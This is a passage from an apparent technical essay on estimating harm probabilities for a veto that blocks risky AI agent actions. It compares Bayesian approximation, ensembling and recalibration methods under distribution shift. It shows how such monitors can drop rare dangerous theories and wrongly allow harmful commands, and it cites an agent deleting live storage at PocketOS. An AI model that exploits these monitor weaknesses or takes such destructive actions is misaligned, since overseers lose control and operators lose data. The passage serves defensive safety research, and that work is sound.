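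The divergence penalises q heavily for covering settings that the posterior rules out, but barely for missing settings that it allows. Suppose the posterior has two separate peaks with 98% and 2% of the probability. If q matches the large peak exactly and ignores the small one, the divergence is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, compared with zero for a perfect match. Kim tries to avoid such omissions by matching the gradients of the two distributions instead, and has applied the method to large image networks. However, when two peaks are far apart, the gradient around the smaller one is the same whether it holds 2% of the posterior or 20%. Matching gradients is therefore not a reliable way to give a rare theory the right weight.

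Treating the weights as independent causes a less obvious error, which Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) worked out for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. If all 50 commands in a log came from a test environment and touched test storage, we can estimate the combined effect of those two features on a risk score, but not their separate effects. When the prior on each effect and the noise both have variance 1, the exact posterior gives the predicted score a variance of 0.020 for a command with both features and 0.50 for a command with only one. The mean-field approximation gives 0.039 and 0.020, so it overstates the variance for the familiar command and understates it for the unfamiliar one by a factor of about 25. The PocketOS deletion was unfamiliar in this way because it came from the test environment but hit live storage.

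Variational inference used to be hard to apply to large networks. According to Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, an optimiser called IVON now does it with about as much compute as ordinary training. To avoid running many sampled networks at prediction time, they pass a mean and a variance through each layer, which takes two to three times as much compute as a single prediction. They measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate on those answers to 0.5%. On a visual reasoning test, that share was 14.6% with their method, compared with 8.2% with an earlier single-pass method. The model would still have to abstain on about 85% of questions, and a veto with an equally strict error limit could face the same problem. The single pass also doesn't produce the individual theories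 that a credible-set rule needs.

The Laplace approximation trains one network in the usual way, then measures how steeply the log posterior falls in each direction around the trained weights. It fits a bell curve that is wide where the log posterior falls gently and narrow where it falls steeply. The full matrix of curvatures for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it, often by keeping only the diagonal.

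SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through during training. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during both training and prediction, so repeated runs give different answers. Neither adds much computation to training. But Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell object in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, while engineers often fix the dropout rate without reference to it.

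The Laplace approximation, SWAG and dropout all explore only the region around one trained network. If a dangerous theory lies at a distant peak of the posterior, running any of them longer won't find it.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues propose training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predicted probabilities. They recommend five by default, each trained on all the data in a different order. Training and prediction both take five times as much computation, but the networks can end up at different peaks of the posterior.

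A deep ensemble gives its members equal weight, whatever their posterior probabilities. A theory with 2% of the posterior gets 20% of the vote if one of the five members learns it, and none if no member does. How often a member learns it depends on the training procedure as well as on the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues see this departure from Bayes as an advantage, because Bayesian averaging tends to settle on a single theory as data accumulate, while an ensemble goes on combining several, which can help when none of them is true.

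Repulsive ensembles add a force that pushes the networks apart during training. The force can act on their weights or on their predictions, and predictions are the better target for a veto because two very different sets of weights may produce the same behaviour. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven methods on three image datasets. The repulsive ensembles generally did best and the mean-field methods, including IVON, did worst. The researchers had limited resources for tuning, so some methods may do better with more of it.

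### How close the cheap methods come

Izmailov and colleagues compared their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference with several methods that need less computation, using the CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images for which a method's most probable class matched the reference's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. For comparison, they also compared one of their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains with the other two.

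| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble comes closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference does, although only variational inference is designed to approximate it. But the gaps are large for deciding whether to veto an action. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, total variation is the difference between the two probabilities, so 0.115 would mean an average error of 11.5 percentage points, which is larger than a 10% threshold. This only gives a sense of scale, because image classification is a different task and most harmless commands are probably easier to judge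 than a blurry photograph.

Some well-calibrated methods did not closely match the reference. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference had the best-calibrated predictions on CIFAR-10, better even than those of the reference, which were underconfident. An operator who uses the averaging rule might reasonably prefer these methods for their calibration. But a cautious rule depends on the individual theories being right, and the calibration of their average doesn't test that.

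### Cold posteriors

In 2020, one result seemed to make accurate approximation pointless. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, introduced a temperature T into the posterior:

P_T(θ | D) ∝ (P(D | θ) P(θ))^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a sharper, "cold" posterior, as if every observation had occurred 1/T times. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Posteriors at temperatures below 1/10 predicted much better, and the benefit persisted down to 1/10,000. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use there is in approximating the true posterior more accurately if that posterior is poor.

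Cooling could stop a veto from blocking harmful actions. In the example with three theories, the posteriors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the harm probabilities are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9. Setting T = 0.5 changes the posteriors to about 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005, which lowers the average harm probability from 2.3% to 0.2%. At T = 0.1, the posterior of the most dangerous theory falls to about 3 × 10^-17. SafeBayes corrects in the opposite direction by giving the evidence less weight.

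Researchers have offered several explanations for the effect. Izmailov and colleagues blame data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. When they turned it off in the code from the 2020 study, the effect disappeared, and their own sampler predicted film reviews best at T = 1. Others suspect curation. If people keep only images with clear labels, each label is stronger evidence than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, augmentation alone and the prior alone, so a single cause seems unlikely. A thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), argues that the effect always implies underfitting, whatever its cause, meaning that the ordinary posterior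 fits the data too loosely.

More recent studies have focused on the approximations. Odgers and colleagues showed that cooling can help even when the prior and likelihood are both correct, because it offsets the excess variance of mean-field inference on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, a warmer posterior came closer to the exact predictions. Cheng and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 down to 10^-7 without data augmentation. Switching between four common types of prior made little difference, but the benefit of cooling was large for mean-field methods and small for most ensembles. This benefit is therefore weaker evidence about the exact posterior than it appeared to be in 2020.

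Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the approximation method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. This is sensible for an image classifier but risky for a harm estimator, because ordinary validation data contain few cases where a rare theory matters. Tuning may therefore select a temperature that removes such a theory from the posterior.

### How a veto loses a theory

An approximation can predict well on average and still be useless for a veto. In the three-theory example, ten independent samples from the exact posterior all miss the 2% theory with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82. With 100 samples, the probability is still 0.13. Getting that probability below 1% takes 228 samples, or about 4,600 for a theory with 0.1% of the posterior. Successive samples from a chain resemble one another, so in practice a chain would need more.

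If the sample misses the dangerous theory, the other two have weights of about 0.918 and 0.082. The averaging rule's estimate falls from 0.023 to 0.005. The maximum-product rule selects the second theory and returns 0.05 instead of 0.9, and the credible-set rule with α = 0.01 does the same. At a threshold of 0.1, every rule allows the action. The cautious rules would have blocked it under the exact posterior, which includes the dangerous theory.

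The loss changes the average by only 1.8 percentage points, so benchmarks of average prediction barely detect it. Sommer and Rügamer say that estimating tail probabilities accurately takes more samples than estimating an average, and perhaps different ones. They hope to reduce computation at run time by compressing a large sample into a small one. For a veto, the compression would have to be designed to preserve rare theories, or it might discard the ones that matter most.

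The credible-set rule is also hard to apply to sampled networks, because it needs the posterior probability of each theory and any exact setting of continuous weights has probability zero. We would have to group networks that behave alike and estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples. If a group appears once in 100 independent samples, its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5%, which is too imprecise for a cut-off of 1%.

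Searching for the dangerous theory may work better than waiting for it to turn up. The maximum-product rule lends itself to this, because the sum that nobody can compute cancels out when it compares theories. Starting from a trained network, a program could adjust the weights to raise

log P(θ) + log P(D | θ) + log h(θ)

where h(θ) is the harm probability that the network assigns to the proposed action. The search would take extra training for every action. It would also compare single points, although a point can score highly while the region around it holds almost no probability. And a network with millions of weights is flexible enough that the search might nearly always find a setting that fits the past data and predicts disaster, so the veto would block almost everything.

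### Amortised inference and the coverage test

Amortised inference does the heavy computation in advance. A program repeatedly draws a theory from the prior and simulates data from it, then trains a network to output the probability of each theory given the data. A single run of the trained network then gives an approximate posterior. Unlike variational inference, this training penalises omitting a theory, but the penalty is small when the theory is rare. For example, reporting 0.2% for a theory that deserves 2% adds only 0.028 to the average loss.

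A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio helped develop, extends the idea to theories too numerous to list. The method trains a network to build a theory piece by piece, so that each finished theory appears with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. With a language model, the theory can be a written explanation, and training makes the model write explanations in proportion to their posteriors rather than to how often people write them. An auditor can check any two explanations by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood and testing whether the ratio of the results matches the ratio of the model's probabilities. But someone has to think of the explanations to check, and a model that learns only from explanations it writes itself gets no correction for those it never writes.

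The best evidence on amortised posteriors comes from science, where a simulator supplies the right answers. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested them for coverage. They drew a true parameter value θ* from the prior, simulated data from it, and computed the smallest region to which the approximate posterior gave, say, 95% probability. They then checked whether the region contained θ*. Over n repetitions,

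coverage = (number of regions that contain θ*) / n

If 95% regions contain the truth less than 95% of the time, the approximate posterior is overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues applied the test to seven algorithms and seven problems, ranging from customer queues to gravitational waves. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made this worse, but large ones, with up to 131,072 simulations, did not always eliminate it. Amortised methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit a new posterior to each observation, and testing them took much less computation. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, but not always enough to prevent overconfidence. These problems had at most three unknown parameters, and the researchers expected similar or worse results with more.

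Later methods have reduced the problem. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, added a training penalty that usually left posteriors close to calibrated or underconfident. The model in *OneFlowSBI* (2026) was calibrated on most test problems but clearly overconfident on one, where it also had to model 92 irrelevant noise variables. In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026), extra sampling for each observation generally brought coverage closer to the right level when the training set was small. A veto could similarly use a quick amortised estimate for most commands and more computation for doubtful ones, but this only helps if the quick estimate flags the right commands as doubtful.

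An estimator can score well on coverage while omitting a theory. Suppose that every case has the posterior from the three-theory example and that the estimator always omits the dangerous theory, which has 2% probability. Its 95% region then consists of the other two theories, which include the truth 98% of the time, so it passes a coverage test at that level. But whenever the dangerous theory is true, coverage is zero. *RECAP* (2026) makes the general point that a region with 95% posterior probability need not have 95% coverage for every parameter value. Hermans and colleagues tested levels only up to 95%, where the omission in this example would show only as a shortfall of less than two percentage points, at levels between 90% and about 92%. The failure becomes clear only at levels above 98%, because the region contains the truth only 98% of the time. A coverage test for a veto therefore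 needs to include much higher levels and report separate results for the theories that predict harm.

The table below compares what each method can offer a veto. A "run" means one prediction by one ordinary network.

| Method | Cost | Theories represented | Can one search for a worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 61 million passes through the data in the reference study; one run per sample | 720 in the reference study | Only among the samples |
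| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Recently, about double ordinary training; up to 1,000 runs per prediction | Often hundreds or more | Only among the samples |
| Variational inference | About one training; many runs, or the equivalent of two to three with a single-pass method | Any number, usually around one peak | Yes, near that peak |
| Laplace approximation | One training plus curvature estimates | Any number around one peak | Yes, near that peak |
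| SWAG | About one training; several runs | Any number around one training path | Yes, near that path |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training; several runs | Many variants of one network | Only among those variants |
| Deep ensemble | Five trainings and five runs by default | Five by default | Only among the members |
| Amortised inference | Many simulations in advance; one run | All those under the prior, though rare ones may get the wrong weight | Yes, if the estimates for rare theories are accurate |
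| GFlowNet on a language model | Extra training; one generated text per explanation | Any explanation the model can write | Yes, by also rewarding explanations that predict harm |

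## Checking calibration when the data change

The coverage tests of amortised posteriors took their test cases from the same simulator as the training data. A harm estimator in use will encounter new codebases, new hosting companies and commands written after it was trained. Researchers imitate this by training a network on one distribution and testing it on increasingly different ones. They know the right answers for the shifted cases, so they can measure accuracy and calibration error at each step. They also measure log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. Confident mistakes lower it sharply. The logarithm is −0.69 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and −4.6 when it gives 1%.

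Accuracy nearly always falls when the data shift, and a calibrated network's confidence falls by the same amount. If the network is right 90% of the time on familiar data and 60% of the time on shifted data, its average confidence should fall from 90% to 60%.

### The 2019 benchmark

The usual view of how networks behave when the data shift comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They compared a single ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, deep ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's probabilities. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer only.

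The training data included handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), newsgroup posts and 37 million records of whether people clicked on an advertisement. To shift the data, the researchers rotated the digits and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the photographs at five strengths each. In the advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The table gives the median calibration error over all the shifted versions, with the upper quartile in parentheses.

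| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Variational inference | 0.064 (0.187) | not run | 0.254 (0.254) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

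Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates get worse as the data shift, whichever method is used, and that good calibration on familiar data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. They found that ensembles do best on most measures, and that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten or more. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the advantage of ensembles doesn't come from size alone.

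The rankings also depended on the task. On the digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on familiar data but performed best under strong shifts. It failed on the advertisements, and the researchers struggled to make it work on ImageNet.

The advertising task most resembles estimating harm, because it involves predicting the probability of a yes-or-no event that happens in only about 25% of cases. Here the ensemble's median calibration error was no better than the single network's, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ensemble was still much better on log-likelihood, with a median loss of 0.552 compared with 0.788 for the single network, an advantage that calibration error alone would not have shown.

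Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test data. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

### Why a more exact posterior can do worse

Evidence from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo suggests that approximating the posterior more accurately would not fix these failures. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a 20-layer network sampled with this method correctly classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, while a single ordinary network correctly classified 69%. On clean images, the sampled posterior was more accurate by over five percentage points. In another test on digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while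 a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

A harm estimator with two inputs shows the cause. The numbers are invented. The first input, x₁, is 1 for a read-only command and 0 for a deletion. The second input, x₂, is a count from a log field that was 0 in every training example. The network has five hidden units, each of which outputs

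max(0, w x₁ + u x₂)

where w and u are the unit's own weights. The log-odds of harm are 3 minus 6 times the sum of the five outputs. Suppose the training data have fixed every w at 0.2. For a read-only command the outputs add up to 1, so the log-odds are −3 and the harm probability is about 5%. For a deletion they add up to 0, which gives about 95%.

The data contain no information about u, because every training example multiplied it by 0. The likelihood is the same whatever u is, and if the prior on u is independent of the other weights, then

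P(u | D) = P(u)

Each u therefore keeps its full prior spread, say a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a software update changes the log field, and a deletion arrives with x₂ = 10. Units with a positive u output 10u, which lowers the estimated probability of harm, and units with a negative u output 0. The estimate stays at 95% if all five values of u are negative, which happens in one sampled network out of 32. In most of the others it drops almost to zero, so the posterior predictive is about 4%. With a threshold of 10%, the averaging rule allows the deletion. A read-only command with the same log entry gets nearly the same estimate, so no threshold would separate the two reliably. A cautious rule that relied on the one network in 32 would block both commands.

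Ordinary training avoids this because it searches for the single most probable setting of the weights. The prior on u is highest at 0 and the data provide no evidence against that value, so every u ends up at 0 and the estimate for the deletion stays at 95%. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained this way, so it has the same protection. Izmailov and colleagues note that the protection comes mainly from the penalty on large weights, and that without it the unused weights would stay at their random starting values. Someone who trains an ensemble as a harm estimator should therefore keep the penalty.

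The problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout training, not only when an input is always 0. The log in which every test command touched test storage is one example, and a deletion like the one at PocketOS breaks its pattern. Adding noise to an image breaks many such patterns, while rotating or stretching the image mostly preserves them. This fits the results, in which the Bayesian networks performed much better under rotation than under noise.

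Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs don't vary. The prior variance of the weights in each direction is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In the example, x₂ has no variance, so the prior variance of u is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the estimate for the deletion stays above 80%. In the experiments, this prior made the Bayesian networks roughly competitive with deep ensembles, although they still did worse than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast. The networks were small, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is so expensive.

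Both the new prior and ordinary training protect the estimate by making the network ignore the unfamiliar input. Ignoring it is right if the log field is noise. But if x₂ were the number of live systems using the storage, a network that ignored it would keep rating familiar commands as low-risk no matter how many systems they could damage. Shift benchmarks mostly test changes that the network should ignore, such as blurring a photograph of a dog, which doesn't change the right answer.

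### Certainty far from the data

The sampled networks in the example at least disagree about the unfamiliar deletion, which an operator could use as a warning. Even an exact posterior doesn't guarantee disagreement about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, imagine a model with only two hypotheses, whose predictions differ for every input. Once the data have settled which is true, no uncertainty remains about any input, even one unlike the training data.

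Real networks can represent far more than two functions, but whether the plausible ones disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior. To study this without approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be calculated exactly for regression problems. This posterior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are related. If that relationship depends only on the distance between the inputs, uncertainty starts out equal everywhere and shrinks only near the data. An operator would want this behaviour, but the infinite versions of common network designs didn't have it. One of them, trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, was more certain about a picture of clothing than about one of the digits in its test set. On small problems, finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian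 Monte Carlo behaved much like their infinite counterparts.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that uncertainty far from the data can conflict with good prediction. They fitted a repeating curve with two priors. The model whose prior assumed repetition had about half the test error of the model with a generic prior (0.014 against 0.029), but it was also confident far outside the data. Such confidence can be justified, as when an estimator assumes that deletions without a backup are permanent and applies this to a hosting company that wasn't in its data. But we can't tell from the posterior whether the assumption is true.

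Unfamiliar inputs are too varied to sample properly, so another suggested test is to generate inputs about which the model is most certain and check whether they resemble the training data. An auditor could test a harm estimator this way by generating commands that all the sampled networks rate as safe and looking for any that are unlike those in the logs.

### Tests on natural shifts

Later studies replaced artificial corruptions with changes that occur in practice. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six datasets from WILDS, which includes satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and online comments. For five of the tasks, training started from a pretrained network, as it probably would for a harm estimator. They combined ensembles with the methods that explore the region around one trained network, so that each member contributed a spread of nearby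 networks. This generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin.

Ensembles were weaker when the researchers fine-tuned large language models to classify text. Variational inference on the last layer was much more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG was the best calibrated. One plausible reason is that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights end up too similar for their errors to cancel out. A harm estimator built by fine-tuning several copies of one language model could have the same problem.

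Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for CIFAR-10. Several newer methods that cover a single peak of the posterior came closer to these reference samples than deep ensembles did, although older mean-field inference had not. Given the result on pixelated images, matching the reference more closely is not clearly an advantage when the data shift.

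Their measure of calibration keeps the sign of the error:

signed error = Σ (n / N) × (accuracy − average confidence)

A negative value means that the network is overconfident overall, though errors in opposite directions can cancel. A veto needs a slightly different measure, one that distinguishes overconfidence that an action is harmless, which causes misses, from overconfidence that it is harmful, which causes false alarms. The operator should subtract the estimated harm probability from the observed frequency of harm, so that a positive value always means understated harm.

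Tests on shifted data can also reveal problems that have little to do with the new data. On a seventh dataset, of tissue images, Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the drop in performance to batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales signals using statistics from training.

The most recent comparison is *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two kinds of network, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, to recognise wakefulness and two stages of sleep in recordings from mice. They used 169 day-long recordings for training and tested nine methods on 36 more from the same source, then on five other groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each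 method gave to the right state, calculated from the paper's average log-likelihoods.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83% | 62% | 85% | 66% |
| Temperature scaling | 83% | 63% | 85% | 67% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 81% | 66% | 84% | 68% |
| SWAG | 87% | 69% | 87% | 70% |
| Deep ensemble | 87% | 74% | 87% | 71% |
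| Ensemble of SWAG models | 88% | 73% | 87% | 70% |

The results support much of the 2019 view. Every method got worse, temperature scaling barely helped, and ensembles did best on the shifted groups. Familiar data were again a poor guide, since mean-field inference did worse than the single network on the familiar recordings but better on the shifted ones. But the ensemble's lead over SWAG was five points with U-Sleep and only one with CNN-GRU. A Laplace approximation on the last layer gave the same results as the single network. Averaging often reduced overconfidence, but it left some methods underconfident on some groups.

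Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether high uncertainty identified the recordings from the new groups. With U-Sleep, the chance that a shifted recording had higher average uncertainty than a familiar one rose from 72% for a single network to 83% for the best ensembles. An older sleep-scoring program reached 88%, even though its probabilities under shift were much worse. A veto could therefore use one model to estimate harm and another to detect unfamiliar commands. None of the methods systematically improved detection of cases where two human scorers disagreed.

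Uncertainty was more useful for deciding when to abstain. The researchers let each method decline its most uncertain cases, measured the error on the rest, and averaged that error over every possible rate of declining. With U-Sleep, a deep ensemble cut this average from 5.4% to 2.7% on the shifted groups. For a veto, declining would mean sending the command to a human. The evidence is thin, since four of the five shifted groups had only four to eight recordings each.

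These rankings may not hold for a harm estimator, which has few harmful examples to learn from. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on five small regression problems, with no shift in the data. They drew 50 random training sets of each size and calculated the probability that one method was truly better than another. With 50 training examples from building energy-efficiency data, Monte Carlo dropout was almost certainly better than a deep ensemble, but with 200 it was almost certainly worse. On data about concrete, neither method had a clear lead even with 500 examples. An operator with a few dozen recorded harms should compare the methods on their own data and repeat the comparison on several random subsets before trusting the winner.

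### Whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members

Studies disagree about whether ensembles improve calibration. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or geographic region. They found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever recalibration method they used. But they also cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found that an ensemble is not necessarily better calibrated than its members, and Wu and Gales, who showed in theory that averaging calibrated members need not give a calibrated result.

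Much of the conflict disappears once we ask whether the members are overconfident to begin with. Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k. The ensemble's confidence is the largest of the averaged probabilities, and it can never exceed the members' average confidence:

max over k of [average over m of p_m(k)] ≤ average over m of [max over k of p_m(k)]

Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence whenever they prefer different classes, and it usually raises accuracy. Suppose each member is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. If the ensemble is right 85% of the time, it is underconfident by at least five points, because its confidence is at most 80%. Suppose instead that the data shift and the members are still 80% confident but right only 60% of the time. If the ensemble is 72% confident and right 65% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls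 from 20 points to seven. Ensembles should therefore help most under shift, where single networks are usually overconfident, and may worsen calibration where the members are already calibrated. In the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, that harm evidently didn't outweigh the benefits.

An ensemble used to veto actions also can't correct an underestimate of harm that its members share, because its estimate for each action is the average of theirs. If the members' estimates average 0.2% over a set of actions in a new environment where the true rate of harm is 1%, the ensemble's estimates will also average 0.2%. The ensemble can still rank the actions better than its members do.

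### Recalibration and when it fails

Recalibration leaves the network alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant T (unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior):

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

The operator picks the temperature T that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled examples the network has not trained on. For a yes-or-no outcome, a T above 1 moves every estimate towards 50%. Changing T never changes the order of the estimates, so it affects a veto in the same way as moving the threshold.

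Temperature scaling can fail even without shift. The timid estimator described earlier gave 0.2% to each of 100 harmful actions and 0.1% to each of 9,900 harmless ones. The best T for those data, about 1.47, raises the estimates to 1.4% and 0.9%, which still leaves every harmful action below the 2% threshold. A more flexible method could learn that a score of 0.2% always means harm. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth adjustments do better than sorting predictions into bins and correcting each bin separately. Those experiments used ordinary test data, so they can't show which methods work after a shift.

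Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, explain that a temperature chosen on familiar data stops working because the best temperature depends on how many of the network's predictions are wrong, and the network usually makes more mistakes on shifted data. They fit one adjustment to the familiar data and a second to a much harder set, which they make by discarding correct predictions until the wrong ones outnumber them, by default ten to one. They then mix the two, giving the familiar adjustment a weight equal to the network's average confidence on the new data divided by its average confidence on the familiar data. If confidence falls from 90% to 72%, that weight is 0.8. The method needs no labels for the new data.

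In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) make stand-ins for the new data by corrupting labelled images at several strengths, and find the best temperature T for each strength. When a batch of unlabelled new images arrives, they use the T from the corrupted set whose average confidence is closest to the batch's. In one example, the T fitted to pixelated images also suited images with elastic distortion, which is quite different. A simpler version, which fits one T to all the corrupted sets together, worked about as well and doesn't need the new images.

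The methods that use the new data infer its difficulty from the network's own confidence. If an estimator is wrong more often in a new environment but its confidence stays the same, Zou and colleagues' method keeps the adjustment for familiar data, and Salvador and colleagues' method picks the mildest corruption. Commands are also harder than photographs to corrupt without changing the correct label. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing "test" to "production" in a delete command may change whether it causes harm, so someone would have to label the altered commands again.

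Salvador and colleagues also describe an older approach, importance weighting, which weights each labelled example by how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. If commands on live storage make up 2% of the labelled examples and 20% of the new data, each labelled example of such a command gets a weight of ten. This corrects for a change in the mix of commands, as long as the same command is equally likely to do harm in both datasets. Weighting cannot correct for commands on live storage if the labelled examples contain none.

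Another remedy is to add a few unrelated inputs to the labelled examples. Roschewitz and colleagues used pictures of textures, which belonged to none of the classes. For single networks, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever recalibration method they combined it with. However, improving calibration under shift often worsened calibration on familiar data. In a veto, this could cause more false alarms on routine commands. The added pictures made the trade-off worse for ensembles.

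With an ensemble, one can either recalibrate each member before averaging or recalibrate the average. Rahaman and Thiery recommended averaging first, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found that recalibrating first works better under shift. This is probably because the average tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so a temperature fitted to it on those data makes its predictions more extreme, even though they should become less extreme when the data shift.

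Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that an ensemble can be overconfident far from the data and underconfident near it, and a single temperature can't correct both. They use two constants. If f_m is member m's log-odds and f̄ is the members' average, the adjusted log-odds are

[f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄)] / c₁

and the ensemble averages the resulting probabilities. The constant c₁ acts like a temperature, while a c₂ above 1 exaggerates the members' disagreements. If all the members give the migration script 27%, changing c₂ has no effect on its estimate. If they are divided over the deletion, a larger c₂ spreads them further apart. On text classification tasks, the method reduced the log-likelihood loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods, and five recalibrated networks could do better than 50 with a single temperature. Still, it learns c₂ from familiar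 data, and it can't create doubt about a command that every member wrongly considers safe.

### Rare harms in a shift test

Nearly all of these studies measure average error on common outcomes. The timid estimator missed every harmful action, yet its calibration error was 0.011, lower than every median in the 2019 table.

Log-likelihood can also hide an understatement of this kind. If 1% of actions are harmful, an estimator that gives every action 0.1% scores only about 0.014 lower per action than one that gives every action the correct 1%. In the sleep study, the gap between the single U-Sleep network and the deep ensemble on shifted data was 0.18, about 13 times as large. A tenfold understatement of the probability of harm would therefore hardly affect a ranking based on such scores. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the Brier score, a common measure based on squared error, is also insensitive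 to the probabilities given to infrequent events.

The rate of harm can also change when the data do. Four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues used include a change in how common the classes are, but most artificial corruptions leave this alone. An agent that moves from a test environment to production may well meet more commands that can do permanent damage. If harmful and harmless commands otherwise look the same as before, the correct adjustment is

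new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the base odds are the overall odds that an action is harmful. If the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, an action that the estimator rates at 2% should have an estimate of about 9.6%. With a threshold of 5%, the unadjusted estimate lets that action through. To make the adjustment, the operator needs to know the new base rate, which is hard to learn while the veto is blocking many of the actions that would reveal it.

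## Using language models to estimate harm

Most of the networks in those tests take one kind of input, such as photographs or sleep recordings. But an agent may delete a block of storage with one command and email a customer with the next, and the evidence about either action may be in a log, a contract or an earlier message. A language model can read all of these. Its training text also covers what commands do and how hosting companies store backups, which a network could not learn from a few dozen recorded harms alone. Anthropic's veto already relies on a language model, and LawZero's short-term plan is to adapt one.

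### Four ways to get a probability

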